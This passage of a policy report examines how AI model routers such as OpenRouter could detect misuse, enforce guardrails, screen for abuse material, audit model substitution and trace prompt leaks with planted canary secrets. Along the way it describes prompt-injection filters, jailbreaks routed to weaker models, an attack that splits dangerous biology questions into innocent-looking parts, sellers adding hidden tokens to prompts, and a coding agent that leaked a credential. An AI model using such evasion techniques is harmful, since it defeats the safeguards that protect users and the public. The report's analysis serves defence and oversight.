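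The case suggests that developers don't need routers to detect misuse on this scale, because sixteen million exchanges leave a statistical pattern. Since a router handles requests to several developers' models, it would help most with small projects, such as a dozen questions divided between two developers. These projects leave no such pattern and are also the hardest to tell apart from ordinary curiosity.

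### The privacy argument

People send routers contracts, source code and questions about their health. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned professionals in those fields to think about Anthropic's 30-day rule before giving Claude Fable another sensitive document. A router's archive would reveal more than Anthropic's, because it would cover the requests an account had sent to every developer's models.

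Courts and investigators could also demand the data a router holds. OpenRouter's enterprise agreement lets the company disclose confidential information when the law requires it, and the company promises to warn the customer first only where the law allows. A company that never stored the text can't hand it over but can still hand over metadata, and OpenRouter does not delete activity logs on request.

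The most serious worry is that someone will use the system for a different purpose. Magnet searches for whatever components its experts list, so a government could ask for a different list to find people organising a protest, or a journalist's sources, and the rest of the software would work unchanged. Companies could also find new commercial uses for the data. Enterprise customers who turn on prompt logging give OpenRouter a permanent licence that includes selling their text in anonymised form. OpenRouter states that it has never sold or licensed prompt data, but customers still depend on its restraint, and companies have broken promises about data before.

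A router can check text without keeping it, as OpenRouter already does when it categorises prompts for its rankings and screens requests for child sexual abuse material. This protects privacy well, but a classifier that keeps no record of past requests has the same weakness as the detector that analysed each session separately and missed more than half of the attacks.

A router could keep Magnet's marks and discard the text. It would then have a record that spans developers, and a leak or court order would expose much less, but the marks would still be sensitive. A note that an account has collected three of the five components of a weapon could do serious damage if it were wrong, and an innocent user, such as a chemistry teacher, would have trouble disproving it without the text. OpenAI's idea of leaving the text with the customer would help, because the customer could produce it to correct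 a mistake.

Google keeps text only after a flag, so most customers have nothing stored. But when someone splits a harmful project across several requests, the early ones look harmless and raise no flag, so they are gone by the time a later request raises one. Isak and Dressman make this argument against any detector that scores text and then discards it. A router could solve the problem by storing everything in encrypted form for a few weeks and decrypting it only after a flag. However, that is close to Anthropic's policy, and the reaction to it suggests that many customers see little difference between an encrypted copy and a readable one.

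Aggregate reports would raise the fewest objections. A router could publish how many requests its classifiers flagged for each model and type of danger, omitting account information and very small counts. These reports wouldn't prevent misuse, but they would begin to show how often people seek dangerous help, which is the largest gap in what routing records reveal.

Aggregate counts could also test whether the more intrusive measures are worth having. A router could keep marks for a few weeks and count the accounts that cross the threshold only when it combines their requests to different developers. The case for storing anyone's prompts at the router would be weak if there were almost no such accounts. If there were many, regulators and customers would at least know what they were giving up by refusing to allow that storage.

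## Which safety rules a router can enforce

To stop someone from doing harm, a router has to refuse their request, change it, or cut off their access; counting suspicious accounts is not enough. It can step in when a customer opens an account, chooses a model, sends a prompt, receives an answer, incurs charges or breaks a rule.

OpenRouter's customers can write guardrails, which restrict what their own staff and programs may do. Developers impose conditions on the routers that sell their models, and the router company can set rules for all its customers. Guardrails can stop an employee's mistake or a runaway agent, but a customer planning an attack can leave them off, so only the developers' conditions and the router company's rules restrain that customer.

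### Opening an account

A router can exclude people only if it has information about them, such as their age, their country or whether another service has banned them. OpenRouter accepts customers who have little more than a Google account or a cryptocurrency wallet. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an AI-written summary of changes to OpenRouter's terms, the company raised its minimum age from 13 to 18 on August 31, 2026, and stopped accepting parental permission. The new limit probably excludes few teenagers, because it applies to OpenRouter's customers, not to the people who use those customers' applications.

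Developers rely on routers to enforce the developers' rules about who can use their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers people who reach Claude through authorised resellers and users of applications built on Claude. The policy also bars use in certain regions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports. Anthropic does not open accounts for a router's customers, so the router has to check where they are. The router has each customer's billing country, but a company in a permitted country could still serve users in a barred one.

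EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that from November 20, 2026, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models need its approval. This requirement covers routers. The services must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and align their enforcement with OpenAI's. An application that uses a model only for its own features does not need approval.

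This rule could change how some routers admit customers. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) discusses b.ai, a router founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. Its more than two million users log in with a blockchain wallet and pay anonymously. Huxiu expects b.ai to have to overhaul this system or give up OpenAI's models, because it would struggle to investigate customers it can't identify. On its busiest day, b.ai handled 18.69 billion tokens, about 0.05% of OpenRouter's daily volume in late November.

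### Choosing models and providers

A router can enforce a list of permitted models without reading any prompts, because it needs only the name of the requested model and the endpoints that offer it. OpenRouter's guardrails let customers restrict both models and inference providers. When several guardrails cover the same request, the strictest applies. If an employee may use providers A, B and C but the API key allows only A and B, requests with that key can go only to A and B. A new guardrail has no effect until an administrator assigns it to a person or a key.

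Developers can make their own models safer, but they can't stop a customer from switching to a competitor's less safe one. A router can block that switch for one organisation or for all its users. When researchers raised doubts in November about how some inference providers handled data, OpenRouter dropped three companies and removed 125 endpoints from the list for customers who require zero data retention. It removed some of those endpoints only as a precaution.

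OpenRouter could also remove models that someone has altered so that they refuse nothing. This may be the most useful safety rule a marketplace router can enforce, because a single decision covers every request for that model, including requests that look innocent. The rule would not affect people who download the model and run it themselves, and it would work only if inference providers label their models honestly.

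### Screening the prompt

Screening a prompt requires access to its text, and often to the earlier conversation. OpenRouter's optional security check looks for prompt injection, in which outside text, such as a hidden line on a web page, contains a command to ignore the model's instructions. The check compares prompts with more than 30 text patterns (Moberg 2026, *Guardrails*). Some of these cover common disguises, such as scrambled spelling, encoded text and extra spaces between letters.

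The customer chooses whether OpenRouter records a match and lets the request through, replaces the suspicious words with a placeholder, or rejects the request before it reaches an inference provider. A separate check looks for seven kinds of personal information, including phone numbers and credit card numbers, and can only remove the information or block the request. Customers can add their own patterns, for instance to keep the name of a secret project from leaving the company.

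These checks are fast and predictable, but they match wording more than meaning. An attacker can rephrase an instruction, and no list of phrases could cover every way of asking for help with a weapon. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe LLM prompts with Firewall for AI* describes a more flexible method used by another kind of intermediary, one that filters traffic on its way to websites and applications. Cloudflare checks prompts with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content. The model is large and needs powerful chips. Cloudflare's design lets it add further checks without increasing the delay, as long as none is slower than the slowest existing check.

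How much such a filter adds depends on which model the customer has chosen. Huxiu reports that OpenAI divides its protections into two layers, one trained into the model and one consisting of the systems and people around it. When another company runs a model, only the trained layer comes with it. An open-weight model run by a small provider may therefore have only that layer. Open-weight models processed 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November, and a router's filter could supply some of the missing layer for all of them.

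### Screening the answer and the tool calls

An answer is better evidence of harm than a prompt because it shows whether the model helped. The content checks in OpenRouter's list of guardrail settings act on incoming requests, so checking answers too would add a safeguard. It would also slow the service down. Many applications display an answer as the model writes it, so a router would have to hold the text until the check finished or risk cutting it off after sending the dangerous part.

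Tool calls are easier to stop in time. To delete a file or send an email, an agent's model returns a structured instruction, which passes through the router to the application that carries it out. The router can therefore block the instruction before the application acts on it.

A router usually lacks the information to determine whether a command is harmful. A command to delete a folder might clear out temporary files or destroy a company's records, and its text can be identical either way. The application can identify the folder and the agent's permissions. A router is better suited to enforcing crude rules that a customer has set in advance, such as a ban on a particular agent sending any email.

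### Capping spending

A router can enforce a spending cap using only prices, token counts and the identity of a key or employee. OpenRouter lets customers set daily, weekly or monthly limits, and rejects further requests once someone reaches one. The limits apply to each person separately, so if an administrator gives three employees a guardrail of $50 a day, they can spend $150 a day between them.

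OpenRouter also adds up spending across one person's keys. In an example from its documentation, an employee named Alice has two keys, each limited to $20 a day. She spends $15 with one and $10 with the other, so neither key has reached its limit, but a separate $20 limit on Alice herself stops both. An administrator could easily miss the gaps in these limits. By default, the guardrail budget does not count spending through a customer's own account at an inference provider, and an employee with keys in several workspaces gets a separate allowance in each.

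A spending cap is mainly useful against a runaway agent or someone using a stolen key. Developers also offer limits, but a router's cap can cover every developer's models together. A cap allows a lot of use when models are cheap. At $0.12 per million tokens, the average price for agentic keys in November, $50 buys about 417 million tokens, or roughly 4,800 typical agentic requests. The Russian hackers whose malware requested Windows commands through Hugging Face needed only short answers, so a spending cap would probably not have stopped them.

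### Cutting off access

A router can close an account and so end its access to every developer's models at once, while a developer can end access only to its own models. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows the company to warn users, slow their requests, or suspend or end their access to its products. Someone Anthropic bans can still use another developer's model, often through the same router account.

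OpenAI's new rule may extend bans further. According to Huxiu, if one approved service bans someone, the others must also stop that person from using OpenAI's models. EconoTimes reports only that companies must align enforcement across "their services", which could mean one company's own services. Under Huxiu's version, competing routers would need a way to recognise the same person, and identifiers that applications make up are a poor basis for that.

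Even a single company finds bans hard to maintain. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes banned users who open new accounts and a team of investigators who look for them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which online platforms exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. A router that joined a similar programme could act on evidence from other services its customers had used.

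### Screening for child sexual abuse material

OpenRouter's clearest platform-wide content rule is its screening for child sexual abuse material. Customers can't turn it off by asking for zero data retention. OpenRouter may keep flagged material for human review and reporting, and for as long as the law requires. It states that this exception to zero data retention does not allow it to store other prompts or train models on them.

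OpenRouter planned to start the screening on October 27, 2026, and it is probably running by now, but the company's documentation leaves some doubt. On November 20, its page on zero data retention still called the change a "planned update". In early December, another page listed abuse review among the current reasons for keeping prompts, but still said the company "will screen" requests. That page also left out the word "all", which was in the earlier notice, so it is unclear whether OpenRouter checks every request.

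United States law requires a company that learns of apparent abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. The law does not require companies to search for such material, so OpenRouter goes beyond its legal duty by searching. According to OpenAI's child safety reporting figures for early 2025, a report may contain the material itself and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and passes it to the police. A router's report may be less informative because the router often knows only which application sent the request.

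Companies usually look for this material with hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching compares an image with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already verified. It makes few mistakes but can't find new images, including those that AI has just generated. Classifiers estimate whether an unfamiliar image is abusive, but they make more errors. The video-generation company Runway uses both, and its staff check everything that either method flags. Runway made 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

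On November 16, OpenAI released a new image classifier, which vetted organisations can use for free. Newsroom America gives these results:

| Who tested it | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on images its users had uploaded | 48% fewer flags than its existing tool, for about the same number of abusive images | Fewer false alarms |
| fal, a platform for image and video models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | How often a strong flag is right |
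| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag |
| SafetyKit, a content-moderation company | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | How much abuse it finds |

The figure from fal is encouraging because it means most of the strongest flags were worth a reviewer's time. But it leaves out the weaker flags and does not show how much abuse the classifier missed. Abusive images are also probably much more common on fal, which people use to make pictures and videos, than in OpenRouter's traffic, which is mostly code and other text.

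The classifier also works less well for some children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that it detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The paper credits OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other companies release no comparable figures and their classifiers may be just as uneven. If a large router used such a classifier for all its traffic, the same weakness would affect every model it offers.

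Using the tool also takes staff. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST offers free software for both steps, but people still have to look at the images.

### Why biology and cybersecurity are harder

Possessing an abusive image is illegal in most countries, whatever the reason. A question about a pathogen or a software flaw is usually legal, and its danger depends on who is asking and why. A filter that blocked the names on government lists of dangerous pathogens would mostly stop medical researchers and students.

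The child-protection system also gives companies verified examples. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases for training and testing its classifier. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs developers to shared lists of fingerprints from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. There is no comparable archive of questions people have asked while planning a biological attack, and a collection of the most useful questions and answers would itself be dangerous.

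There is also no equivalent of NCMEC to sort through reports of most other dangers, so a company has to decide for itself when a conversation is alarming enough to tell the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether that number is too high or too low.

The legal definition of abuse material also leaves some cases unclear. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* describes people using AI to generate synthetic images, alter real ones and scale up grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Grooming happens in conversation, so a filter has to interpret it in context, as it would a question about explosives.

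A router could still screen for biological and cyber misuse without a legal definition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already do this under their own policies, and OpenAI can now require approved routers to match its safeguards. But each developer's rules are different. A router could apply each developer's rules to that developer's models, but a customer could then resend a refused request to a more permissive model. Applying the strictest rules to every model would prevent this but block more legitimate work. For many open-weight models, the developer has no contract with the router, so the router would have to write the rules itself.

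### How many flags would be false

A filter that is almost always right can still produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. OpenRouter reported in August that it handles 10 trillion tokens a day. If the average request has 5,400 tokens, that is about 1.85 billion requests a day.

This figure is also reasonable for late November. Requests were much longer by then, but token volume had more than tripled. Agentic keys accounted for 79% of about 36 trillion tokens a day. At 86,200 tokens per request, that is about 330 million requests a day. These were 21% of all requests, so the total would be about 1.6 billion a day.

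Now suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Of the 18,500 harmful requests each day, the filter catches about 17,600 and misses about 900. It also flags about 1.85 million harmless requests. The share of its flags that are right is

correct flags ÷ all flags = 17,600 ÷ (17,600 + 1,850,000) ≈ 0.94%.

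So about 99 of every 100 flags would be false. If OpenRouter blocked every flagged request, it would refuse 1.85 million legitimate ones a day. If people spent three minutes reviewing each flag, the company would need about 11,700 reviewers working eight-hour days, but it had 100 employees in October.

A second check could reduce the flags to a number that people can review. A larger AI model, too slow and expensive to run on every request, could examine only the flagged ones. If it recognised 90% of the harmful requests among them and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, it would pass on about 15,800 harmful requests and 18,500 harmless ones a day, so 46% of the remaining flags would be right. Reviewing these roughly 34,300 daily cases would take around 215 people.

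These results depend heavily on what share of requests are harmful, which nobody knows. The table varies only that share and keeps both filters the same.

| Harmful requests | Correct flags after one filter | Correct flags after the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.94% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 7.9% |

Staged review catches fewer harmful requests than a single check, 85.5% instead of 95% in this example, because each stage misses some. The example also overstates the second check's accuracy, because the harmless requests that reach it are the ones the first check mistook for harmful. Both checks may wrongly flag a thriller writer's scene about a poisoning, for instance. The router's operator would have to measure the second check's error rate on requests that the first had flagged, because a test on ordinary traffic would make it look more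 accurate than it is.

Suppose one request in 100,000 is abusive and a filter catches 95% of those. To match fal's 72%, the share of flagged requests that are actually abusive, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 270,000. Hash matching may come close to that rate. A classifier for dangerous biology questions is much less likely to, so a router should probably use it to choose which requests to examine more closely and leave blocking to a later stage.

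A milder response to a flag can also reduce the harm from errors. When ChatGPT detects an attempt to find abuse material, OpenAI now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. It closes accounts and reports users to the authorities only for repeated violations, according to Newsroom America. A short pause does much less damage to an innocent person than a permanent ban. On a router, however, pausing one account for a day could cut off every user of an application.

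### Sending sensitive requests to a safer model

A router could send a suspicious request to a model with stronger safeguards instead of refusing it. False alarms would then do much less harm. In the example above, users would still get answers to the 1.85 million harmless requests, though perhaps more slowly or at a higher price. If the safer model cost $1 more per million tokens, rerouting every flagged request would add about $10,000 a day.

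In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some emotionally sensitive ChatGPT messages to a reasoning model, which it considered better at handling people in distress. Some paying users objected that they had lost the model they had chosen.

Routers that choose models mainly by cost and difficulty can weaken safety. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three research routers and two commercial ones. One of them sent every coding and mathematics question to its most powerful model, even when a simpler model would have been good enough, but sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models. Jailbreak attempts can look like simple requests, and a router that considers only difficulty handles them the same way. The models in that test are now old, but the design flaw would matter just as much with newer ones.

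A router that chose models by safety would need test results for each model on each type of danger, since a model that responds well to someone in crisis may still write malware. It would also need the customer's permission, because most customers of a marketplace router name the model they want, and sending their text to a different one could violate their data policies and break their software. Switching models halfway through an agent's task also loses the cached history, which makes the next request more expensive. OpenRouter's guardrail settings include no option for choosing a safer model, but a customer could reasonably want that option, with a notice whenever the router uses it.

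A safer model also has to recognise the danger, and GPT-5 often failed to do so when Brown and colleagues had a small model send it biology questions in innocent-looking parts. A router that sent every part to GPT-5 would have given the attacker the model the attack was designed for.

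## Checking which model answered and what happened to the data

A list of permitted models is of little use if an inference provider runs a different model under a permitted name. Usage statistics can mislead for the same reason. A safety test of a popular model applies to all the traffic recorded under that model's name only if every provider runs the version the testers examined.

A router records which model it requested and which company it sent the request to. It can't observe what happens on that company's computers, so it often has to rely on the provider's statements about which model produced the answer and whether anyone kept the prompt. The model's identity is easier to check because different models tend to give different answers, whereas the customer sees no difference between a prompt that was deleted and one that was secretly stored.

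### What counts as substitution

Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the name the customer asked for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list four forms: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a version with further training, and a quantized version. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.

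The obvious reason for a provider to swap models is to charge for an expensive one while running a cheap one, though it might also do so to cope with heavy demand. Either way, safety test results for the original model may no longer apply. Further training in particular can weaken a model's refusals without making it noticeably worse at ordinary work.

Differences between honest providers make substitution harder to detect. Li and colleagues found that 23 of the 29 providers on the Chinese router AI Ping offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Across the models studied, providers differed less in listed price than in speed, error handling and the length of text they accepted. A provider that cuts off long prompts can look as if it is running a worse model. Choosing among providers cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with the official service, but Li and colleagues warn that this doesn't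 prove the cheaper answers were as good.

### Judging a model by its answers

Models choose their words partly at random, so two honest copies of a model will answer the same question differently. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers. In Cai and colleagues' notation, P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) is the probability that the provider's service does. For an honest provider,

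P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x that customers might send,

and an audit looks for evidence that the two sides differ.

Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai and colleagues asked several models identity questions 500 times each. The models could name their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or quantization. A hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama usually changed the family they named.

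Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise each model's style. In earlier research, such classifiers identified different models with about 98% accuracy and distinguished larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues tried this on quantized copies of four models, accuracy fell to between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

Model equality testing compares a batch of the provider's answers with a batch from a copy the auditor trusts. For each pair of answers, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculates

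difference = (average match within the provider's batch) + (average match within the trusted batch) − 2 × (average match between the batches).

If the same model wrote both batches, the result should be close to zero. Suppose answers of 50 tokens match at 12 positions on average within each batch but at only 11 between batches. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 11) = 2. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random batches, recalculates, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result of 2 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

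Cai and colleagues applied this test to quantized models, using 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, which is also its false-alarm rate. It did better on two models with 70 billion parameters, but only when most of the answers came from the quantized version. When a provider used that version for 20% of requests, the detection rate fell to about 5%.

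The test can also wrongly flag honest companies. Cai and colleagues found large differences between copies of the same model, even at Together AI, a well-regarded provider, because companies run models with different software.

Benchmark scores are easier to interpret, but mixing defeats them too. Suppose the real model answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly and the substitute answers 75%. The table shows roughly how many answers an auditor would need for an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

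| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Average score | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 33 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 118 |
| 20% | 87% | 670 |
| 10% | 88.5% | 2,600 |

A provider that recognises the benchmark's questions could answer those with the real model and everything else with the cheap one, and then no number of benchmark questions would reveal the substitution. A confirmed drop doesn't prove substitution, because settings or software can cause one. DeepSeek and DigitalOcean showed a gap this large on OpenRouter's test board while running the same weights.

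*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that providers would find harder to recognise. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the provider and many from a trusted copy of the model, scores them all, and notes where the provider's answer ranks. With 99 trusted answers, an honest provider's answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. If they bunch together, the provider is probably running something other than that model.

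With the same limited number of requests, this test detected quantization, harmful retraining and complete replacement more reliably than earlier tests. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can get for open-weight models but not for Claude or GPT. Because the test compares behaviour, legitimate differences in software could presumably trigger it too.

### Token probabilities

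Some services return the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens along with the text. These are much more informative than the text alone, because a quantized model may choose the same word as the original but give it a probability of 71% instead of 74%. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for up to 20 candidates for each token, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

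In the April 2025 version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues considered this the stronger method where it was available. They were much less hopeful in the later conference version. Systems in commercial use don't produce exactly the same probabilities each time, even when the model hasn't changed, and this variation defeats the comparison. They concluded that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable".

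That conclusion is fair for a provider that quantizes a model slightly or swaps it occasionally, but it seems too harsh for crude fraud. If a provider replaces a good model with a much worse one for every customer, a few dozen well-chosen questions will usually reveal the difference.

### Fingerprinting ten commercial services

Cruder forms of substitution do seem to occur. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial services that sell access to many companies' models. They call these services gateways, though they mostly describe what a marketplace router does.

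Their tool, GateScope, sends models questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography. The model has to list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. GateScope reduces each response to a fingerprint, a set of measurements such as whether the answer is correct, how many steps it took and how long the steps were. For each model, the researchers train a separate classifier to distinguish its fingerprints from those of the other models. They first validated the method on the developers' official services.

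GateScope also tests services with a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, changes the subject, revises the preference and later asks the model to repeat it. A service that secretly drops earlier messages to save money will tend to fail this test. Another check compares the number of tokens sent with the number billed.

Lin and colleagues found silent model substitutions, poorer memory in long conversations, and charges that differed from the published prices. They tested ten services, which is too few to estimate how common these problems are across the market. A customer who receives the wrong model also can't tell from these tests whether the router or the inference provider behind it made the swap.

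### Two million planted secrets

None of these tests shows whether a provider kept the prompt. To investigate that, researchers at Dragos, a company that mainly protects industrial systems, used canary tokens, which are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Starting in July, chief research officer HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported the results on November 19.

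The secrets included web links, passwords, references to private code repositories and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each one went into a single prompt to a single provider. Moore also controlled the systems where anyone would have to use the secrets, so a login attempt with one showed which prompt it had leaked from.

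The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what came back.

| What the researchers observed | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole every request sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October | An attacker was copying the provider's traffic | How many real customers lost data |
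| A Chinese AI lab's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models | Software extracted the links, even from about two-thirds of the requests marked no data collection or ZDR | Whether the lab kept the rest of the text |
| Someone on a home connection in France typed in passwords from two prompts | A person had read those prompts | How many other people were doing the same |
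| Someone posted a link in a Chinese workplace chat 24 days after the researchers sent it | A copy of the full prompt still existed | Who had stored it, and why |

Attackers had broken into three providers, the first in mid-July, and none knew until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, a couple of hundred Amazon keys leaked. Some came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying text as it arrived. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers tested some keys within hours and tried to add their own users to the accounts. The same systems were handling real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

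Some of the stolen requests carried the zero data retention (ZDR) flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Even if a provider keeps its promise not to store prompts, an attacker can still copy them in transit.

Other leaks came from sellers on one inference marketplace, who didn't need to break in. They offered models at the lowest prices, turned on logging and collected the requests that customers sent. One planted key reached the marketplace through a router whose operator was forwarding some requests there without telling customers. The operator has told Dragos that it has stopped.

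The researchers also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Such text could contain instructions that change how a model behaves, so a customer may get an odd answer even from the model they requested. GateScope's comparison of token counts could reveal the added tokens, at least if the seller reports the true count.

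### What silence means

When someone uses a canary, it proves that the prompt leaked somewhere along its route. It doesn't always prove that anyone stored the text, because a scanner can extract a link in transit and open it seconds later. A long delay is better evidence of storage. If the request passed through several companies, the canary doesn't identify which one was responsible. Some uses may also be innocent. One large US provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service, but visiting links is part of what a search service does.

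Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose someone copies a share f of all prompts, and tries to use each copied secret with probability u. The chance that n independent canaries all stay silent is

(1 − f × u)^n.

If a thief copies 1% of prompts and tries half of the secrets in them, there is about an 8% chance that none of 500 canaries will be triggered, and a 0.7% chance that none of 1,000 will be. But if a provider stores prompts for training and nobody tries the secrets, u is zero and no canary will be triggered, however many the auditor sends. Canaries can therefore show that a provider has broken a ZDR promise, but they can't show that it has kept one.

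Real leaks also come in bursts, which the formula does not account for. Two million prompts spread evenly over the 2,000 routes and nearly five months would be about seven per route per day, so a theft lasting an hour could easily fall between two prompts.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenRouter announced on November 22 that it had removed three providers and 125 ZDR listings, and it notified all customers who might have been affected. An endpoint can regain its listing only after OpenRouter has received and validated assurances. As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, relays a report that they were Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. These may not be the same three providers where Dragos found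 attackers.

OpenRouter links to notices from Together, Novita and Phala. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) told customers about a leak of prompts from June and July. Together's staff had collected samples for testing from requests to three open-weight models and stored them in a private repository. One of the company's AI coding agents then published a password to that repository (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). An outsider downloaded the samples and, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, tested secrets found in them. Researchers had planted five of the secrets as decoys.

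Novita's notice concerns requests for models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. MiniMax publicly explained on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, stored the links in logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has since disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from those logs. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that outsiders had obtained prompts or answers.

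MiniMax's account closely matches the behaviour Dragos described, although Dragos did not name the Chinese lab in its study. Requests to American companies that resold the lab's models set off the same scanner, so customers who had chosen an American provider were still sending text to China. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, has advised customers to treat any secret they sent to three of those models as exposed. Dragos also observed someone's software trying to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts, but only in prompts sent to the unnamed lab's models. Opening links to check them for security threats would not explain these copying attempts.

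Phala, which published a preliminary incident report, should have been among the hardest providers to steal from because it sells only inference on hardware designed to keep prompts secret even from Phala.

### Attested hardware

Such hardware runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a machine whose contents the provider's staff can't read. The chip signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies which software is running. Before sending an encrypted prompt, the customer's program compares the certificate with published fingerprints of public source code. If that software stores nothing and loads only weights with the right fingerprint, the customer can check both the model and the data policy without trusting the provider.

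*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* recommends TEEs for detecting substitution and found that they slowed inference only modestly. In theory they are the best remedy available, but the November incidents show that their effectiveness depends heavily on proper use.

According to Miller, the server that attackers breached at Phala was running in a developer bypass mode, which left the protection off. The attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected environment. An independent developer had reported similar problems before. Phala had been handling 40 to 75 billion tokens a day for OpenRouter but has received no traffic from it since November 11.

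At NEAR AI, another provider of this kind, the protection was on but did not stop an attack. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models inside the TEE, to run code on one server. The attacker could have seen requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The certificate would have been accurate throughout, because it shows only which software is running, not whether that software is safe.

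Miller adds that NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative controls. The company teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July and noticed the missing password in August, but missed the two flaws that let the attacker exploit it. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a different weakness in the encryption that the reseller Venice uses. Venice's server handles the key that determines who can decrypt an answer, so an insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Publishing the source code made all these problems discoverable but did not guarantee that reviewers would find them. Miller knows of no professional audit of this software apart from one of a shared component in 2025.

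Adoption is also low. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens, so a rule that allowed only attested endpoints would exclude almost all of the platform's current traffic.

If a prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the provider's TEE, the router can't screen it for child sexual abuse material or anything else. A router operator could run its own filters inside a TEE and publish their code, so that customers could confirm that the filters do only what the operator says. This would preserve both privacy and screening, but it would add another protected system that needs competent auditors.

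### Testing providers all the time

OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run canary tests continuously. A router is well placed to do this because it sends its tests from the same account as its customers' requests, so a provider would struggle to treat the tests differently. The tests would need to resemble real work and carry varied user identifiers, or a provider could learn to recognise them. Computing cost is no obstacle, since a thousand prompts of a thousand tokens each would cost 12 cents at November's average agentic price of $0.12 per million tokens.

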